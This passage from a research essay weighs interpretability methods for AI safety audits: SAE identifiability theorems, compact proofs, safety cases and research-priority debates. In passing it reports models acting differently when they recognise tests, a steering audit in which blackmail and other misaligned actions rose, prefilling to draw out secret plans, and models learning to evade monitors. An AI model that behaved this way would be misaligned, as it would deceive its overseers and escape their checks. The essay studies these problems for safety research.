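This list is useful even when no SAE meets the conditions. For example, an auditor who learns that sentiment and topic always changed together in the data knows which texts to collect before steering with either. But the list is only as reliable as the proof behind it, and Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen one of their conditions after a computer check of their proof.

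Reproducibility is the other benefit. A weak form of it needs no guarantee, because a developer can give the SAE's weights to an outside auditor, who can then check every finding on the same dictionary. That is not enough if the auditor has reason to distrust the developer. Suppose a troubling latent appears in one training run out of ten. A developer could train several SAEs, publish one without the latent, and truthfully report that the published dictionary contains nothing of concern. An auditor who retrained the SAE once would also miss the latent nine times out of ten. If every run gave the same dictionary, the developer could not pick a favorable one, and a single independent run would expose a doctored dictionary. Careful rules about who trains the SAE, and with which seed, would provide some of the same protection without a guarantee.

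Labels would also carry over from one run to the next, along with any corrections people have made to the machine-written descriptions. This would help most when a team repeatedly retrains SAEs on the same model with more data or a different seed. If the model changes, the labels need checking anyway, because a latent with the same atom may respond to different text.

### Proofs about behaviour instead of features

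An auditor could also ask for a mathematical guarantee about what the model does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for a toy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network used in language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which was 99.92% on average, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

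The researchers then worked out how the models solve the task. Each model pays more attention to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for every increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about the rest. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy on average. Proofs that rely more on the explanation take about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guarantees only about 70%.

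Unlike a label on a latent, a compact proof stays valid when the explanation behind it is poor. Wherever the explanation is incomplete or wrong, the method assumes the values that would hurt accuracy most, which weakens the bound but never makes it false. Nobody has to show that the explanation is the only one possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which uses compact proofs to grade explanations, stresses that they can start from any causal explanation, whatever method produced it.

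The obstacle is that worst-case errors compound. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build such a proof from a crosscoder. If a layer can stretch an incoming error by a factor $K$ and adds a new error $\tau$, the bound after layer $l$ is

$$\varepsilon_l = K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$, a bound that starts at zero grows to about 10 after ten layers, which is useless if the activations have length one. The paper's bounds are meaningful only within a single feedforward block, not for a whole model.

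Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, but the proof treats the strongest one as if it acted alone. In a language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total input from features to a neuron. A training penalty raised this to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The proof about behaviour helped improve the dictionary by showing which of its shortcomings made the model hard to reason about.

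Other researchers have proved narrower statements about somewhat larger networks. Ladner and Althoff bound how far an SAE's output can be from the activation anywhere in a region around an input, which covers possible synonym replacements. Training an SAE to reduce this bound lowered it by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. The proof covers each layer separately, using regions built from activations collected at that layer, so it doesn't yet cover how a reworded sentence affects the whole model.

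*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does something similar for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It uses existing verification software on image models to find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's across a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling failed under tiny changes to the input.

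Such a proof does not require the circuit to be unique. One of their toy networks, like the four-neuron network described earlier, contains two circuits that match it on every input and share no components. An auditor could use either to predict the network's output.

Proofs about behaviour could also help with rare events, where a claim that a behaviour is absent is weakest. An auditor who relies on sampling needs hundreds of millions of tokens to estimate the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in 100 million. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, gives a method that uses the weights instead of samples. It beats sampling for wide, untrained feedforward networks. The paper suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. Trained language models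 are very different from the untrained networks it studies.

All these proofs need a property that someone can state precisely, such as "outputs the largest number" or "the SAE's error stays below 0.5". "Never deceives its developers" is not precise enough, and a proof about a stand-in, such as a deception classifier's score, is only as good as the classifier. A proof also holds only for the inputs it covers, so an auditor still has to argue that deployment will stay within them. A theorem about features has an advantage here because it doesn't require anyone to define the harmful behaviour in advance, which is why people turn to dictionaries when they don't know what they are looking for.

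### What regulators and safety cases ask for

An official requirement for either kind of guarantee would fit naturally in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to accepting that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Its description of model evaluations covers a range of methods, without singling out identifiability theorems or proofs about behaviour. Signatories would have a reason to adopt identifiable dictionaries if these became the accepted way to audit a model, but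 the results on Pythia show that this is far off.

Anthropic has gone further in considering interpretability as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. On its Alignment Science blog, it sketched such arguments for models at ASL-4, a high tier on its scale of AI safety levels. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the sketches, lists the three approaches as mechanistic interpretability, controlling a model that might be hostile, and analysing the incentives created by training. Roger Grosse, who wrote the sketches, said that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. They were hypothetical examples, not company policy, so they don't commit Anthropic to either kind of proof.

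Anthropic later wrote a real safety case, as a pilot, about the risk of misalignment in its current models, and said it knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Claude Opus 4, with information from hundreds of people, and a 60-page report built around nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The developer needs evidence that each pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would block it. Monitoring and limits on what the model can do may supply that evidence without a list of the model's features. But the list of pathways may also be incomplete, because the nine are only representative and no theorem shows that they cover every route to harm.

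## How much research effort each approach justifies

A safety case can use evidence from probes, steering experiments, monitoring and perhaps one day a dictionary with an identifiability guarantee, and researchers have to decide how much time to spend on each. The table shows how the methods in the earlier sections have performed so far.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can anyone check them? | Result on real models | Effect on a downstream task |
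|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE judged by readability | None | Readable latents reflect what the network learned | Yes, with a randomised network as a control | Randomised networks can score as well as trained ones | Weak link to steering |
| Linear probe | None | Training examples resemble later inputs | Partly, with varied test data | Near-perfect on harmful requests in new disguises | Beats SAE probes on most tasks |
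| TopK SAE with a uniqueness theorem | The dictionary is unique | Exact reconstruction, an astronomical number of samples | Yes, and they fail | Average similarity of about 0.80 between runs | Most matched latents get similar descriptions |
| Group Bias Adaptation | A simplified version finds every true feature | Random atoms, features that rarely occur together | Hardly, and some look false | Reconstructs about as well as TopK | Not yet tested |
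| Identifiable SAE | Two runs agree on atoms and codes | Tiny error on every activation, distinct atoms, varied codes | Partly, and the error is far too large | Near-perfect on artificial data, mixed on Pythia | No clear gain |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Latents match the changes between paired texts | Concepts vary separately across the pairs | For concepts someone can label | Large gain on some word pairs, small on safety benchmarks | Steers gender, but may change the story too |
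| Steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit | None | The direction represents only test recognition | Partly, with random directions and neutral scenarios | Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8–9% on one test | Showed that the audit's clean result depended partly on test recognition |

No method with an identifiability theorem has yet clearly beaten simpler methods on a safety task. The two most useful entries for safety work, the probe and the steering directions, have no guarantee. But the methods with theorems date from 2025 and 2026 and have had few downstream tests.

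### The argument for working on tasks

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but they did not claim that SAEs are useless. They thought such a large investment had made most sense while SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability, which they no longer expected. They still wanted people to find out why SAEs fail on downstream tasks, train adequate ones with fewer resources, and fix known faults one at a time. Their example of such a fix is the Matryoshka SAE, which makes a fairly small change to the training loss. It seems to have greatly reduced the fault in which one latent takes over part of another's direction, as the latent for "short" did to the one for words starting with "S".

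In a later essay, Google DeepMind's team makes this a general policy. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five because advanced AI might arrive that soon. It adds that even if advanced AI is twenty years away, researchers who get frequent feedback make faster progress. Its target for open-ended exploration is two weeks. After that, a researcher should look for an objective task on which the new insight makes a difference, and if there is none, extend the period at most once or move on.

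A rough calculation shows when such a limit makes sense. In the six months that one long project takes, a researcher could try 13 directions for two weeks each. Suppose that a share $g$ of all directions are good, and that a good one shows signs of life within two weeks with probability $s$. The short trials identify $13gs$ good directions on average and the long project finds $g$, so the limit wins if

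$$s > \tfrac{1}{13} \approx 8\%.$$

This optimistically assumes that the researcher has 13 equally promising ideas. For work on theorems, $s$ may well be below 8%, since a half-finished proof doesn't improve results on a task. The essay allows longer periods for areas with slow feedback, such as new network architectures, and work on theorems seems to be another such area.

The team would also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by whether it helps with tasks, and it doesn't accept evidence stated only in interpretability's own terms. For example, it prefers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" to "this latent affects the model and seems to represent test awareness". By that standard, a high consistency score is not yet a result, but it would be a result if a second team recovered the same steering vector from its own training run and found that it had the same effect on behaviour.

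The essay makes a claim about which approach the next researcher should work on. Its authors disagree about how much undirected work there should be, and they find it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

### Work whose value nobody can foresee

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, replied at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) describes how Galileo improved the spyglass and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the spyglass at the sky, which had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

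A reader objected that Galileo was not acting out of idle curiosity, because he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revised story is closer to DeepMind's advice, since Galileo had a question and an observation that could bear on it. It is also a success story, and we don't hear about the times people pointed an instrument somewhere interesting and learned nothing.

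The essay contains better evidence for undirected work. Its opening example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, came from a small Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey. According to the essay, the project began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. Many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone more often, so a team that had optimised for that could have stopped too early. The essay's DeepMind authors attribute the team's success to good judgement and early access to new frontier models, and doubt that most researchers can copy it.

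The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin also distinguishes engineering from science. He says engineering may well reduce the risk from AI, but only if we get lucky. He wants more work whose success we would know about in advance. One person replies that monitoring a model's written reasoning, among other methods, could prevent a catastrophe, but concedes that we might not know beforehand that these methods had worked. Another commenter points out that curiosity about intelligence also helped create the problem.

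A theorem seems to let us know something in advance, but only if we can check its assumptions. The consistency theorem comes closest to doing this, but consistency is a much weaker property than safety.

### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

DeepMind's lie detector catches only models that announce their lies. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. A review of the essay, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the change of direction but describes this as the main risk of the approach.

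The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), worries more about the effect on the field. He imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for changing a chosen metric, such as a rate of deception. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort than prompting but compete with it on the second scoreboard. Only projects that change the metric therefore survive, and understanding no longer counts separately. He advises researchers to commit to one scoreboard.

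This selection effect is plausible, but it doesn't explain why SAEs lost ground at DeepMind, mainly to linear probes and steering vectors, which also use model internals. His main example also counts against his argument. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to translate activations into text. As he notes, Anthropic's researchers admit that the text may describe things that the activation does not contain. Researchers could build a task to measure how often that happens by planting a known objective in a model and counting the translations that report objectives it doesn't have.

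His advice is sensible for a single project, where an unclear aim makes failure hard to recognise. A field can keep both measures of success by having different people work towards each. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both camps, likewise says each gets something important right and misses something.

### Methods that may not survive better models

Another objection concerns *prefilling*, in which a researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. DeepMind's essay reports that this was the best way to get models to reveal secret knowledge. A commenter expects prefilling to stop working as models become more alert to it. He suggests teaching a current model about prefilling, then comparing the technique with methods that use the model's internals. Someone who is apparently one of the essay's authors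 replied that artificial models are acceptable for testing one specific prediction, but doubted that exploring them freely would reveal much about real ones. The two largely agreed in the end.

Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, makes the general case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that if we know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on new models, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails. He also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with over 1,500 channels in total. His group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though in models it trained specially to have sparse connections. He says every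 existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests.

In the most sceptical reply, a commenter argues that nobody could answer arbitrary questions about a large model with certainty, because that would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in it. If ambitious researchers settle for less, he doesn't see how they differ from pragmatic ones. He still wants some ambitious work to continue, since it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems. Another commenter worries about obfuscation. A model trained against a warning signal may learn to evade it, whereas a deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

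That second commenter considers a research direction promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. DeepMind's team also plans about ten years ahead. So the two sides differ more in how much evidence of progress they need along the way than in how long they can wait.

Gao's programme tests a circuit by experiment, whereas an identifiability theorem would prove that no other circuit fits. His argument about future models only partly supports work on such theorems. A theorem explains why a method works when certain conditions hold, and a new model may violate them. But a researcher who can measure those conditions may get the warning that Gao wants.

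### People and compute

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic agenda. The agenda's boundary is loose, since the people listed range from Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, to the philosopher David Chalmers, and the outputs include Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective.

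Only three people wrote the paper on identifiable SAEs, and only five wrote the one on Group Bias Adaptation. Several of these eight work in academic departments, including Yale's department of statistics and data science. In its essay, DeepMind advises researchers to choose problems that suit their skills, so some of these people should probably keep proving theorems. The argument for moving effort towards tasks applies more strongly to the larger number of researchers who train ordinary SAEs and compare reconstruction errors.

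Compute is a minor consideration at the scale tested so far, 4,096 latents. A plain TopK SAE takes four hours to train, and the identifiable design takes about an hour longer. Training a second SAE to measure consistency adds another four hours, and nine runs, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, would take 36 hours in total. With a million latents, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the multi-step encoder's extra matrix would have a trillion entries unless someone finds a more compact form.

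### Matching the effort to the purpose

If researchers already know the concept they are looking for and can label examples of it, a guarantee adds little over any time horizon. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the data determine a sparse shift autoencoder's steering vectors only up to a linear map, separating those vectors requires pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. But under the same linear model, subtracting the activations of such a pair already gives the steering vector, apart from its length. The data needed to strengthen the guarantee therefore make the autoencoder unnecessary for steering. The Sonnet 4.5 audit uses contrastive pairs in the same way. SAEs do sometimes perform better than other methods on known concepts. DeepMind's essay cites a study in which they seemed better at detecting personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in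 English.

If the target is unknown and results are needed soon, ordinary SAEs are worth using as they are, because an auditor can check each finding with experiments. Reducing the compute SAEs require would help more here than an identifiability theorem, because the auditor could then search several SAEs.

In principle, uniqueness matters most for claims of absence, but it is not the place to start. In the previous section's invented example, each of six steps was 90% likely to be sound, and removing all doubt about one of them raised the chance that all six were sound by 6 percentage points. The gain would be 0.3 points if the other five steps were each 50% likely to be sound, and 9.5 points if they were each 99% likely. Work on uniqueness becomes more valuable as people improve the data, the labels and the detection limits, so in the short term those deserve most of the effort.

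Over the longer term, a few small teams working on guarantees seem easy to justify. The potential gain is large, the work takes few resources, and AI systems are starting to help with the proofs, as GPT-6 Astra did for Nelson and colleagues. The teams should favour theorems whose conditions researchers can measure. Guarantees would also be useful outside safety. Nelson and colleagues note that scientists who use SAEs to interpret their data need tests with stable statistical power, which they may not get if the SAE changes with the random seed.

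### Cheap intermediate steps

Some work would be useful whichever side is right about the larger question. The simplest is to publish a consistency score with every dictionary, as Song and colleagues propose, which takes one more training run. The score should cover codes as well as atoms, and the second run should see the data in a different order. The score also needs to appear beside the reconstruction error and the share of dead latents, because otherwise Goodhart's law would apply here too.

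Researchers should also diagnose low scores. They can freeze each dictionary and compute its codes with a search algorithm, as Nelson and colleagues did. If the codes from two runs then agree much better, the encoder caused the low score. If not, the problem is probably in the dictionaries, or the activations are not sparse sums of atoms.

The largest gap in the table is between the identifiable SAE's near-perfect consistency on artificial data and its mixed results on Pythia, and more experiments on artificial data could help to explain it. Nelson and colleagues generated their artificial activations without noise, and the full design reconstructed them almost exactly. Its squared error was 0.001 for random atoms, compared with 0.148 on Pythia. The researchers could add noise until the errors match, then make some atoms occur together or vary the number of active atoms, and see which change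 destroys the consistency. Each artificial run used 40,000 batches of 2,048 activations, about a sixth as many as the Pythia runs, so it would take under an hour at the same speed.

The next step is to test the designs on a real network whose features are already known. Gao's sparse models are one candidate, because his group says a day's work is often enough to understand one of their circuits fully. Researchers could train SAEs on such a model and check whether the designs with theorems recover its known features more often than plain ones do. Or they could plant a concept in an ordinary language model and compare the designs' detection limits for it. DeepMind's team is wary of toy models and planted behaviours because the quirks of these setups may not carry over to frontier models. Success in these tests would therefore be limited evidence, but a theorem-based design that failed them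 would be a poor candidate for an audit.

Finally, researchers need a test that can show the benefit of identifiability guarantees. The standard tests can't, because they choose new latents for each SAE. In a fairer test, one team would label the latents of its SAE and choose some for steering. A second team would retrain the SAE, match its latents to the first team's, and reuse the labels and steering strengths unchanged. The share of the original effects that remained would measure how much work a consistent dictionary saves, and researchers could compare it with what contrastive pairs achieve for the same concepts.
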